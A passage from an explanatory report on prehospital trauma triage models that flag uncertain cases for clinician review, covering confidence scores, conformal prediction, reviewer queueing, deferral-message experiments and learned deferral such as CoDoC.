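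When the model made predictions for 80% of patients and flagged the rest, this confidence score cut under-triage from 11.2% to 5.3% in the smaller of the two hospital datasets. In the larger one, it cut under-triage from 9.6% to 4.7%. A simpler rule, which flagged the patients with the highest expected penalty for error, reached 5.1% in the larger dataset, about nine-tenths of the same reduction. Among 1,000 patients, the confidence score would avoid about three more unflagged errors than the simpler rule.

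Those errors are probably disagreements with a nurse, because the model's predictions were compared with the five urgency levels that staff had recorded at triage. Qiang and colleagues don't say who assigned the levels, but in American emergency departments this is usually a nurse's job. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, published by AHRQ, an American agency for healthcare research, describes a project to help nurses predict how urgent a case is. If a nurse underestimated an older patient's injuries, the model's prediction counted as correct if it made the same mistake and as over-triage if it correctly rated the case as more urgent.

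Under-triage here includes any level that is too low, even when the model places a patient with a minor problem just one level below the nurse's choice, so the 4.7% doesn't show how many critically ill patients the model missed.

A service can reduce under-triage without flags by penalising it more heavily when training the model. Qiang and colleagues also tried this. Penalising under-triage five times as heavily as over-triage, rather than equally, reduced under-triage from 13.0% to 8.0% but raised over-triage from 12.6% to 18.5%. A fair test of flagging should therefore compare it with a model trained this way.

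### Tests on degraded data

Qiang and colleagues also damaged the test records on purpose, without retraining the model. They hid half the available vital signs and other structured data, removed half the words, or replaced the complaint with one from a patient at a different urgency level.

In the larger dataset, the reliability scores fell to 0.68 of their normal value for the structured data and 0.71 for the text. The model's measure of disagreement separated swapped complaints from genuine ones with an area under the curve of 0.82 in that dataset and 0.80 in the second.

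The structured-data score had to fall when readings were missing, because it is a weighted share of the readings present. The result for swapped complaints is more impressive, since the model had to detect that two plausible pieces of information didn't fit together. But the study doesn't report how many patients the model under-triaged without a flag once the records were damaged. Missing data can lower a confidence score but still leave it above the threshold for patients whom the model triages incorrectly. The readings were also deleted at random, whereas an ambulance crew may skip a blood pressure reading because the patient is bleeding heavily.

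### Confident false reassurance

*CURA* measures the most dangerous kind of error with a false reassurance rate, which is the share of patients with a bad outcome whose predicted risk and uncertainty were both below 0.1. The models used hospital discharge summaries to predict outcomes such as death within seven days of leaving hospital. The method trains a model to assign high uncertainty to predictions that are likely to be wrong, and pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the rate among similar patients. It had the lowest false reassurance rate on four of the five outcomes.

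The definition of "safe" is less strict than it looks. The uncertainty score is calculated from the predicted risk and is highest at 50%. A score below 0.1 already means a predicted risk below about 1.3% or above 98.7%, so the separate requirement of a risk below 10% only excludes the very high predictions. Only 0.88% of patients died within seven days, so a patient with a predicted risk of 1% could be above average and still count as "safe".

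A developer could also lower the false reassurance rate by raising every prediction slightly, without changing the order of the patients. The other comparison in *CURA* is therefore more convincing. Each method gave seven-day mortality predictions for the same share of patients, and *CURA* counted the missed deaths per 1,000 of those patients. The new method missed fewer deaths across most of the range of shares.

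Trauma researchers could adapt the measure by counting the severely injured patients who get an unflagged low-risk answer. In the example, that is 5 of the 170 severe injuries, or 2.9%.

### A benchmark of cost-based flagging

Singh and colleagues ran the broadest test of flagging that treats some errors as worse than others, using seven kinds of model on 15 public datasets. The datasets cover subjects such as loan defaults, truck failures, mammograms and hospital readmissions, but not emergency triage. A miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The system flagged every case for which conformal prediction gave no label or more than one.

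The benchmark strongly supports using a separate conformal cut-off for each label. With a coverage target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of rare-class cases when all labels shared a single cut-off, compared with 92.2% when each label had its own.

The evidence that flagging saves money is weaker. With a review at 0.5 and a perfect reviewer, the study reports an average cost of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a single cost-based cut-off without reviews. But its summary table gives 0.340 for that same cut-off, and 0.021 for a version of flagging that sends 71.9% of cases to reviewers. The 0.021 appears to leave out the cost of the reviews. Adding it gives:

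0.021 + 0.719 × 0.5 = 0.38

On those figures, flagging would cost more than the single cut-off.

Singh and colleagues also calculated the highest review cost at which flagging is still worthwhile. It rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. If the model's probabilities were accurate and a false alarm had a cost of 1, a review with a cost above 1 would never be worthwhile, because the system could give a positive answer instead and risk at most one false alarm. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from reviewers correcting for inaccurate probabilities. Recalibration might have achieved some of that benefit at a lower cost.

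### Count the severe injuries missed without a flag

Overall error is a poor guide to a trauma threshold because so few patients are severely injured. The next table compares two invented systems that each answer 800 of 1,000 patients, 31 of whom are severely injured:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among unflagged patients | 38 | 20 |
| Severe injuries missed among unflagged patients | 2 | 8 |
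| Error among unflagged patients | 5% | 3.5% |
| Share of all severe injuries missed without a flag | 6% | 26% |
| Cost of these errors, with a miss at 10 | 58 | 100 |

System B makes fewer errors, but it leaves four times as many severely injured patients with neither trauma-centre care nor a review. Doctors at the trauma centre will soon discover a false alarm, but a badly hurt patient whom the system rates as low-risk and doesn't flag may wait for hours at a local hospital before anyone realises how serious her injuries are.

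A service should therefore judge a threshold mainly by the share of all severely injured patients whom the system misses and does not flag. A system could avoid such misses by flagging everyone or by sending everyone to the trauma centre, so the service also needs to know the share of patients flagged and the rate of over-triage among unflagged patients. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* similarly recommends that, for conformal prediction, coverage be reported together with the flagged share and the accuracy of the definite answers.

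Developers should choose the threshold on one group of patients and count the misses in another, since a threshold will look better than it is on the patients used to choose it. The second group has to be large. If a system misses 2 of 100 severely injured patients and doesn't flag them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the true rate could still be above 5%. At the English rate, finding 100 severely injured patients again takes about 3,200 ambulance records with known injury scores, in addition to those used for calibration.

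## Route flagged cases to a clinician

A flag has no effect until someone acts on it, so before a service turns on a flagging system, it has to decide who reviews the flagged cases, how soon they must answer, what information they see, and what the crew does if no answer comes.

### Who reviews

The crew can review a case fastest because they are already with the patient. A participant in the Swedish design workshop said that if the model disagreed with them, they would think "I've missed something here". But the crew learns nothing new by rereading the same numbers, so a flag sent back to them should specify a check, such as taking a second blood pressure reading or asking a relative a particular question.

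A remote clinician brings more experience but relies on the crew to examine and treat the patient. *Perceived benefits and limitations of remote decision-making support for ambulance clinicians* (Eaton-Williams, 2025) describes one NHS ambulance trust where advanced paramedics advise crews remotely. *Tele-EMS physicians improve life-threatening conditions during prehospital emergency missions* (Schröder, Beckers and colleagues, 2021) reports that paramedics in the German city of Aachen can consult a remote emergency physician at any time.

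The triage nurse or trauma team leader usually hears about a patient when the ambulance is already on its way to their hospital. By then, they can still change the size of the team that meets the patient, but they can rarely change where the ambulance goes.

It isn't clear how much better doctors are than paramedics at field triage. In *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009) found that anaesthetists on ambulances and helicopters serving a Norwegian hospital had 2% under-triage and 35% over-triage, compared with 17% and 66% for paramedics. In *Field triage in trauma*, Sandberg (2009) objected that dispatchers send the helicopters when they already suspect major trauma, and ordinary ambulances otherwise. The anaesthetists were also at the scene, so their results are weak evidence of how well a doctor would do by phone.

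Physicians sometimes judge urgency differently from paramedics. In *Alternative Destination Transport*, paramedics and emergency physicians sorted 503 general emergency patients into three levels of urgency and agreed on 71.8% of them. Paramedics put 74 patients in the lowest level, and the physicians rated 35 of those as more urgent, including ten as emergencies. The comparison doesn't establish who was right.

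### Remote advice about the destination

The closest study to what a flagging system needs is *Right patient to the right place* (Choi, Huh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a 24-hour hotline in South Korea on which trauma surgeons advise ambulance crews about treatment and transport. Under-triage, meaning that a severely injured patient did not go directly to the trauma centre, fell from 32.7% in 2016 to 6.3% in 2021.

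We can't credit the hotline with the whole fall in the under-triage rate. The trauma centre was new, and its staff also ran 38 training sessions and gave crews feedback after each handover. Under-triage affected 55 of 168 severely injured patients in 2016 and 52 of 820 in 2021, so the number of under-triaged patients hardly changed, while the number who came directly rose from 113 to 768. Surgeons on the phone may have sent many of them there, but a growing trauma centre would receive more patients anyway. The registry also mainly covers patients who eventually reached the centre, so it may leave out severely injured people who stayed elsewhere. Choi and colleagues did not measure over-triage.

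Another limit of the hotline is that crews phone only when a patient meets the field triage criteria, so they must already suspect a serious injury. Ground-level falls accounted for 25% of the under-triaged patients and under 2% of the others. Crews don't call about patients like the woman in the kitchen, but a flag could prompt them to.

In Scotland, experienced paramedics at a "trauma desk" in ambulance control listened for major trauma among all emergency calls. *Impact of a dedicated trauma desk in ambulance control* (Bruce, Parker and colleagues, 2014) reports that the average time to assign a critical care team fell from 19 minutes to 6. Control cancelled 31.5% of the teams that the desk sent, compared with 56% of those that other staff sent. The desk chose which team to send, not which hospital to use, and it operated only from 08:00 to 18:00. A flagging system with those hours would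 need another way to handle flagged cases overnight.

The German randomised trial *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies* has the strongest study design. For patients with severe but not immediately life-threatening conditions, support from a remote physician was no worse than the usual physician-based service in terms of adverse events from treatment. Paramedics managed 58% of the patients in the remote group without any physician. The trial is good evidence that remote advice can be safe, but it did not test decisions about where to take trauma patients.

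### How soon the answer has to come

Advice about which hospital to go to is most useful before the ambulance leaves the scene, although a crew can sometimes divert on the way. Advice about the trauma team can wait until shortly before arrival. A service therefore needs to know how long flagged patients will wait for a reviewer.

A simple queue gives a first estimate. Suppose flags arrive at random, and one reviewer takes them in order. Reviews average four minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones (mathematically, an exponential distribution). Then:

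share of time the reviewer is busy = flags per hour × 4 ÷ 60

average wait in minutes = share busy × 4 ÷ (1 − share busy)

With six flags an hour, the reviewer is busy 40% of the time, and the average wait is 0.4 × 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.7 minutes. Doubling the flags makes the wait six times as long:

| Flags per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait before the review starts | Cases with no answer within 10 minutes |
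|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 1 minute | 14% |
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 minutes | 22% |
| 9 | 60% | 6 minutes | 37% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 61% |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 85% |

At 15 flags an hour, the reviewer can't keep up and the queue grows without limit.

If crews in a region assess 30 injured patients an hour, flagging a fifth of them produces 6 flags an hour, and flagging two-fifths produces 12. A daily average can hide long waits at busy times. Suppose a service gets 12 flags an hour for four hours each evening and 4.8 an hour for the rest of the day. That averages 6 an hour, but a third of flagged patients arrive during the evening peak, when the average wait rises towards 16 minutes as the peak continues.

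Four minutes may also be too short. Reading the ambulance record is quick, but talking to the crew and the daughter takes longer. If reviews average eight minutes, six flags an hour keep the reviewer busy 80% of the time, and the average wait is 32 minutes.

With 12 flags an hour and four-minute reviews, adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait from 16 minutes to about 46 seconds, because both reviewers are rarely busy at once. A service that can't afford a second reviewer could review patients below the trauma-centre cut-off first, since only their reviews can prevent misses. If these patients make up half of those flagged, they wait 5.3 minutes on average. The others wait 27 minutes, but their crews can set off for the trauma centre in the meantime.

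### What the crew sees

The most detailed work on the ambulance crew's side of the system is the Swedish project to turn OSISP into a tablet tool. Bakidou and colleagues began with a seven-hour workshop for eight people: three with experience as ambulance staff, two ambulance doctors, a trauma surgeon and two people from industry. Three of the eight also co-wrote the study. The group mapped every step of an ambulance call for a pedestrian hit by a car, then discussed what would change if the patient were an older person who had fallen at home.

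They thought help would be most useful in borderline cases like the fall, where crews may not even know whether the main problem is an injury or an illness. They wanted OSISP to run in the background and provide a second opinion, leaving the decision to the crew. They also wanted its support when lowering a patient's priority, which they felt needed a solid basis. This use is risky because OSISP's low predictions were too low in Norway.

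The resulting design has three possible outputs: "severely injured", "not severely injured" and "unsure". The health service sets the confidence needed for a definite answer. An earlier version gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, but the researchers dropped it after reading that people interpret such numbers differently. They found no studies of how to show a model's confidence to ambulance crews.

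The screen also lists information the crew has not yet entered, so they know what to find out. It ranks the missing items by how much each could change the prediction, giving priority to those that could raise the risk, and can show only the top three. But the list can include only information that OSISP uses. That excludes anticoagulant use, which may be the most useful thing to ask about for the woman in the kitchen.

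Timing also limits the tool. OSISP uses 13 kinds of information, counting all injury locations as one. At most six are available when the crew receives the call, and all 13 are available only after the crew has assessed the patient. An "unsure" result early in the call would therefore often mean only that nobody has examined the patient yet.

Two features of the design would need to change in a system that relies on review. A "severely injured" prediction triggers a yellow warning triangle, but any other result, including "unsure", triggers only a discreet notice, which a busy crew could overlook. The design also has no function for passing the case to another clinician, so the crew has to resolve an "unsure" result on its own.

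Bakidou's 2025 thesis describes the first usability test. Staff from one Swedish ambulance station took part in 34 sessions of up to 75 minutes. They read three cases and judged whether each patient was critically ill, first with partial information and then with the full description and the tablet. They gave the tool an average score of 76 out of 100 on a standard ten-question usability scale. Bakidou interprets this score as good with room for improvement.

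The test could not show whether the tool helps with borderline patients. She had designed two of the cases, an older woman who had fallen and an injured skier, to be difficult, but almost everyone found them easy from the description alone. She recommends trying the cases on a few ambulance staff before the next test.

The participants' behaviour was more informative than the score. They tended to look at either the prediction or the list of reasons, not both, and ignored the extra explanations behind the main screen. Many overlooked the body diagram for marking injuries, which is a serious problem because OSISP's accuracy depends heavily on injury locations.

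### What a remote reviewer needs

The Swedish screen is designed for the crew. A remote reviewer also needs a way to talk to the crew, the reason for the flag, the crew's own opinion, and the time by which the crew wants to leave. Video can add information that the record lacks. For *The Experience of Using Video Support in Ambulance Care*, Vicente, Johansson and colleagues (2020) interviewed Swedish physicians who already use video to support crews. In the German trial, remote physicians had treatment guidelines on their screens, which may help explain why they did better than physicians at the scene on several secondary measures.

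It is less obvious whether the reviewing clinician should see the model's prediction. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* used simulated emergency department decisions to test hiding predictions that were likely to be wrong or very uncertain. Only a test with real clinicians can show how hiding predictions affects them.

### Match the response to the reason for the flag

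Asking a senior clinician is the most expensive response, and for some flags it is the wrong one:

| Reason for the flag | First response |
|---|---|
| An important input is missing | The crew obtains it and runs the model again |
| A reading is implausible or keeps changing | The crew repeats the measurement |
| The record is complete, but the risk is near the cut-off | Someone asks questions that go beyond the model's inputs |
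| The patient is unlike those in the training data | A senior clinician reviews the case |
| The crew and the model disagree | The crew reassesses the patient, then asks a senior clinician if they still disagree |
| There is no time left for any of these | The crew follows a default agreed in advance |

Software can detect missing and implausible readings directly from the record, but it can't reliably distinguish the two cases below them in the table. A sensible system would therefore deal with the missing and implausible readings first and send only the remaining flags to a reviewer, which would also shorten the queue.

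Repeating measurements has the best evidence from live trauma care. Between February 2010 and December 2012, researchers ran a system called APPRAISE on two Boston helicopters to detect serious bleeding. Liu, Khitrov and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of Vital Signs to Identify Patients with Substantial Bleeding*, explain how it worked:

1. The software discarded unreliable readings, for example when the pulse from the heart monitor didn't match the pulse from the blood pressure cuff.
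2. Several small models, each using a different combination of vital signs, estimated whether the pattern looked like bleeding. The software left out any model with a missing input and averaged the rest.
3. It repeated this every two minutes, using all the reliable readings since the start.
4. A statistical test issued an alert only when enough evidence had built up.

The test in step 4 compares how likely the results would be in a bleeding patient and in one who isn't bleeding. In a simplified example, each new result is twice as likely in a bleeding patient, so the ratio of the two likelihoods grows from 2 to 4, 8 and then 16. If the limit for an alert is 10, the system raises the alert on the fourth result, six minutes after the first.

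Waiting reduces false alarms but also delays true ones. In *Automated Analysis of Vital Signs Identified Patients with Substantial Bleeding*, Reifman, Liu and colleagues report that APPRAISE identified 7 of the 9 Boston patients who later needed at least nine units of blood, typically within 6 to 10 minutes of the start of transport. It also raised an alert for 17 of the 178 patients who needed no blood. An alert at that point would give a hospital time to prepare blood, but it comes too late to choose the first destination because the patient is already in the air.

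Repeating the measurements helps when the readings are noisy or the patient's condition is changing. It would do little for the woman in the kitchen, because her beta-blocker could keep her pulse normal however often the crew measures it.

### When nobody answers

Every service needs a default for reviews that don't arrive in time. Upgrading every unanswered case, by taking the patient to the trauma centre or calling a full team, is cautious but isn't always the least harmful choice if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary journey, and a flagged patient has a 6% risk of severe injury. The expected harm is 0.6 at the local hospital and 0.94 at the trauma centre, so without a reviewer the crew should go to the local hospital.

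Crews have more reason to upgrade a patient when the model's probability is doubtful. If a crew has not recorded a blood pressure because they are busy controlling bleeding, the model may underestimate the risk. A service can check its past records for this. If patients with no blood pressure reading were severely injured more often than the model predicted, crews should upgrade such patients by default.

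The cut-off is also lower when an unnecessary upgrade does less harm. If a smaller trauma team could prevent the same harm as a full response, and calling it unnecessarily were only a fifth as bad as an unnecessary journey, the cut-off would fall from 9% to 0.2 ÷ 10.2, or about 2%.

A Norwegian hospital tried using a smaller trauma team for some patients, although not in response to flags. According to *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, the share of major trauma patients whom no team met fell from 28.4% to 19.1%, while the share of team calls for patients without major trauma rose from 61.5% to 71.6%. For every 100 patients with major trauma, there were about nine fewer misses and 90 more unnecessary calls, or roughly ten extra calls for each miss avoided. Many of those calls were for the smaller team, so they took fewer staff than full ones. But the published percentages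 imply that about 40 of the 183 major trauma patients in the later period got only the smaller team, and the study counted them as correctly triaged.

The default destination should normally be the one the cut-off recommends, except when the missing data are of a kind that past records show to be dangerous. A smaller trauma team is a reasonable default if the hospital can enlarge it quickly. The crew should not wait at the scene beyond the agreed time for either decision.

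### No published trauma system does this yet

No published trauma system appears to have used a model's uncertainty to route live cases to a clinician. A single PubMed search found none, but it covered only papers from 2023 onwards and did not include preprints or news reports, so it could have missed an earlier system or a recent pilot.

APPRAISE comes closest to routing uncertain cases to clinicians among the systems that have run on live trauma patients, because it held back its alert until the evidence was strong enough. But the researchers hid its output from the flight crews, and the system did not pass uncertain cases to anyone.

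The Dutch triage app is further along in practical use. *Accuracy of Prehospital Triage of Adult Patients With Traumatic Injuries* covered 80,738 patients and found a lower risk of under-triage after ambulance services introduced the app, with no change in over-triage. Bakidou explains that the app's model recommends a trauma centre if it predicts a severe injury and another hospital if it doesn't, so it has no option to send a case to a reviewer.

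In general emergency care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* suggests that a senior clinician could check cases where the nurse and the model disagree. This is also a proposal for future use.

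## Test whether clinicians decide better on flagged cases

Before an ambulance service changes anything, researchers can use past patients whose injuries are already known to test whether clinicians do better than the model on flagged cases.

### The experiment

Developers would run the model on past ambulance records and keep the patients it flags. They would then randomly assign clinicians to one of three conditions:

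- **No model output:** the clinician sees the patient's record and chooses a destination.
- **Flag alone:** the clinician also learns that the model was too uncertain to give an answer.
- **Flag and prediction:** the clinician sees the flag and the predicted risk.

Clinicians in all three conditions would judge the same patients. The researchers would score each decision against the injuries that scans, operations and post-mortems later confirmed, counting misses and unnecessary journeys separately.

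If clinicians who see no model output do no better than the model on flagged patients, they probably have little to add. Comparing these clinicians with the group that sees only the flag isolates the flag's effect. Showing the prediction as well might help clinicians or mislead them.

The setting has to be realistic. Clinicians should have a few minutes per case and be able to question someone playing the ambulance crew. They should see flagged and unflagged patients in roughly the proportion they would at work, because they would soon start to ignore a flag that appeared on every case.

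If clinicians miss 15% of severely injured patients without a flag and 26% with one, the researchers would need about 210 judgements of severely injured patients in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each clinician judges 20 flagged patients, six of them severely injured, the study would need 35 clinicians per condition, or 105 across all three conditions. It would actually need somewhat more, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

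Many studies of deferral, which means passing a case from a model to a person, skip this test. They use decisions that doctors made on their own to calculate what would have happened if the doctors had handled only the uncertain cases. The chest X-ray study by Farzaneh and colleagues used this method, so its result depends on the assumption that physicians read flagged images the same way they read any others.

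### What a deferral message does

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption with wildlife photographs. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether there was an animal in the picture. A model had deferred on all 80, but the participants didn't know that. For a random half of the photographs they saw a message that the model had deferred, and for half they saw its prediction, which gives four combinations:

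| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% correct | About 56% correct |
| Deferral message | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

The figures in the right-hand column follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. The deferral message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers believe people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

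Jabbour and colleagues got a less welcome result from 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician decided which of three treatments to give to nine patients with respiratory failure. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of a model's predictions or only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. These are the results for the predictions that the system was designed to withhold:

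| | No AI | Predictions shown | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring cases with the predictions hidden got rid of the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses, which are the more harmful error in triage.

The two studies may have reached different results because their tasks differed. Bondi's participants answered one yes-or-no question per photograph, whereas Jabbour's clinicians often saw predictions for some conditions and a deferral message for others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions that did have predictions. A triage system that predicts only severe injury is closer to the wildlife task, but one that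 also predicts transfusion and surgery, and flags only some of these predictions, is closer to the hospital task. The hospital study is more relevant in other ways, since its participants were clinicians making treatment decisions.

In this study, however, the three cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference between them and the later cases, including the rise in misses. Case order can't explain the difference between the two AI groups. A trauma experiment should vary whether the cases with or without AI come first.

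Experience with decision-support tools may also matter. The deferral message raised the miss rate by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Training might therefore prevent most of the harm, but the researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group contained more physicians and older people. A one-line explanation evidently isn't enough training, since the miss rate rose even though every clinician in the deferral group had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

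### Whether to show the prediction

Both experiments seem to favour hiding the model's prediction on flagged cases, but both used predictions that were worse than those a reviewer would normally see.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong, a higher share than any real flag achieves. Bondi and colleagues chose their photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them, although it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred on.

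The wildlife results allow a rough estimate of when showing a prediction starts to help. Without a deferral message, seeing a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The two effects cancel when:

share of predictions that are right = 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 5.1) = 63%

The chest X-ray model was right on 59.6% of the images it was uncertain about, just under this figure. A trauma model might do better or worse on its flagged patients, and ambulance clinicians may not react as the online volunteers did, so the experiment needs to test both versions of the flag.

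### Prediction sets and explanations of uncertainty

Another option is to show people the set of labels from conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. A conformal set gets larger when the model is less certain, so its size indicates the model's uncertainty, unlike that of a fixed-size set.

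It's unclear how much of this benefit would carry over to triage. With only two labels, a set that contains both flags the case but doesn't give the reviewer a shortlist. The comparison was also between two kinds of set, so it doesn't show whether a set is better than a probability.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) describes ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognise and explain when a diagnosis is uncertain. Its developers compared medical experts working with and without it on 200 cases. With ConfiDx, the experts were 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate.

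This is surprising, because ConfiDx disagreed with the experts in the right places:

| Experts' initial diagnosis | ConfiDx agreed | ConfiDx disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right (162 cases) | 148 | 14 |
| Wrong (38 cases) | 10 | 28 |

Flagging every disagreement would have selected 42 cases, including 28 of the experts' 38 errors (74%), an excellent result compared with the models discussed so far. Yet the experts' accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because ConfiDx's alternative was also wrong in some of these cases, or because the experts didn't trust it. A trauma study that asked reviewers only whether they felt more aware of uncertainty could therefore appear successful even if the same patients still went to the wrong hospital.

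### A language model on paediatric trauma calls

The closest study in trauma comes from the University at Buffalo. Balaji, Fox, Seger and colleagues (2026, *Journal of the American College of Surgeons*) gave a language model transcripts of ambulance crews' calls to a hospital about injured children. The model summarised each call and recommended how large a trauma response to prepare. According to the university's account (Goldbaum, 2026, *Trauma triage is challenging*), more than 98% of the words in the calls were not medical, and the summaries were about 80% shorter than the transcripts.

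Across 133 cases, the model was about as accurate as trauma staff. When staff had made a wrong decision and then saw the model's output, their odds of correcting the decision tripled.

The effect of tripled odds depends on how often staff would have corrected themselves anyway. If they would have corrected 10% of their wrong decisions, tripling the odds raises that to 25%. If staff got 27 of the 133 cases wrong, the model's output would lead to about four more corrections. But if staff also abandoned four of their 106 right decisions because of the output, there would be no net gain. A study of advice needs to report both how many wrong decisions staff corrected and how many right ones they abandoned.

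Neither Goldbaum's account nor the study's stated conclusions mention an uncertainty estimate or a flag, so the study appears to have tested a model's advice rather than the flagging of uncertain cases. It was also retrospective, and Balaji and colleagues call for further work on clinical outcomes before anyone uses the model widely. The study does suggest that trauma staff will change their minds when a model gives them a reason to. Reviewers must be willing to do this if the system is to show them its prediction.

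### Copying the model's answer

A reviewer who repeats the model's prediction only adds delay. In the wildlife experiment, seeing a prediction moved people's answers towards it about 8% of the time, with a rate of 11.6% when they were unsure and 4.5% when they were confident. This is a problem for flagging because reviewers will often be unsure about the same patients whose injury severity is hard for the model to predict.

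People also tended to follow the model when it was wrong. Without a deferral message, they were right in only 41.9% of those cases, which is worse than guessing. In the respiratory failure study, clinicians' accuracy likewise fell from 62% to 50% when they saw predictions that were mostly wrong.

People don't always follow a model's output, though. Bondi and colleagues cite research on a child maltreatment hotline in which staff changed their decisions in response to a risk score but still recognised many of its mistakes. The ConfiDx experts may have relied on the model too little and ignored useful disagreement. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses with an AI tool in a live emergency department identified patients who needed critical care more accurately.

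The simplest protection is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the prediction. This also records how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. But it takes a few extra seconds, and reviewers may stick too stubbornly to their first answer, so the experiment should test this version too.

### Treating an unflagged case as safe

Crews may pay less attention when there is no flag, a risk that came up in the Swedish workshop.

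In the wildlife experiment, researchers assigned deferral messages at random, so photographs with and without a message were equally difficult. People were right on 60.4% of the photographs with the message and 57.4% of those without. Bondi and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of the message. But participants knew that the model sometimes deferred, so they may have taken the absence of a message as a sign that a photograph was easy and looked less carefully. The results fit both explanations because the experiment had no comparison group that was unaware the model could defer.

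Some evidence suggests that crews can use unflagged predictions safely. The Dutch triage app has no flags, and under-triage fell after ambulance services introduced it. If crews did become less careful, the app's benefits apparently outweighed the harm. However, crews have more reason to trust unflagged predictions when they know the system flags uncertain ones.

Researchers could measure this by including severely injured patients whom the model confidently rates as low-risk. One group of crews would see these predictions in a system that flags uncertain cases, and another would see the same predictions without being told about flags. If the first group catches fewer of the mistakes, the difference is the harm caused by crews taking reassurance from the absence of a flag. The service should subtract that harm from any benefit of having reviewers check flagged cases.

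### Ignoring flags that come too often

Hospital staff learn to dismiss alarms that are nearly always false, and reviewers could do the same with flags. In the earlier worked example, which assumed 170 severe injuries per 1,000 patients, the model would have missed 12 of the 200 flagged patients, or one in 17. At the English rate of 31 per 1,000, with the same miss rates and number of flags, only about one flagged patient in 90 would be one the model would have missed. A reviewer handling six flags an hour would see such a patient roughly every 15 hours, which would make it hard to stay alert.

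The experiments give no sign that people ignored the messages. Half the wildlife photographs carried a deferral message, and the messages still improved accuracy. Clinicians in the respiratory failure study rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), so they evidently noticed the deferrals. But each session lasted about half an hour at most, which is too short to rule out alert fatigue that may take weeks to develop.

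Once reviewers are at work, a service could monitor their accuracy by occasionally sending them a past case whose outcome is known. If their miss rate on these cases rises from month to month, there are probably too many flags. Reviewers should know in advance that some cases will be tests, and the tests must never delay a real patient's care.

### Learning to defer

So far, the flags have depended only on the model's uncertainty. But reviewers can also get those uncertain cases wrong, and they can do better than the model on some cases where it is fairly confident. A method called learning to defer uses reviewers' past decisions to find the cases where they do better.

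The best-known medical example is CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built it to work with any existing model without retraining it. It needs three facts about each past patient: the model's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis. It then works as follows:

1. Separate the patients who had the disease from those who didn't.
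2. For each possible score, estimate how often the clinicians were right and how often the model was right in both groups.
3. Combine the two groups, using a weight that reflects how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
4. Defer at the scores where the clinicians come out ahead.

An invented version for trauma has 1,000 patients, 31 of them severely injured. Missing a severely injured patient counts as 10 and an unnecessary journey counts as 1. Under the model's rule, everyone with a predicted risk above 9% goes to the trauma centre.

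| Predicted risk | Patients | Severely injured | Harm from model's errors | Reviewers' misses | Reviewers' false alarms | Harm from reviewers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 800 | 8 | 80 | 3 | 60 | 90 |
| 5% to 9% | 100 | 7 | 70 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| 9% to 20% | 70 | 8 | 62 | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| Above 20% | 30 | 8 | 22 | 2 | 6 | 26 |

The learned rule would flag the two middle groups. Reviewers catch more of the severe injuries in the lowest group too, but cause so many unnecessary journeys there that total harm rises.

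The table leaves out the reviewers' time. With the earlier penalty of 0.5 for each review, the totals in the two middle groups rise to 82 and 75, so neither group is worth flagging. Developers should therefore include a penalty for each review when they train the rule.

### How well learned deferral works

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer. In Britain, two readers examine every mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this whole process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, and sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for the readers alone. The average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every individual reader whose decisions it had not learned from, so a service may not need to retrain it each time a reader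 joins.

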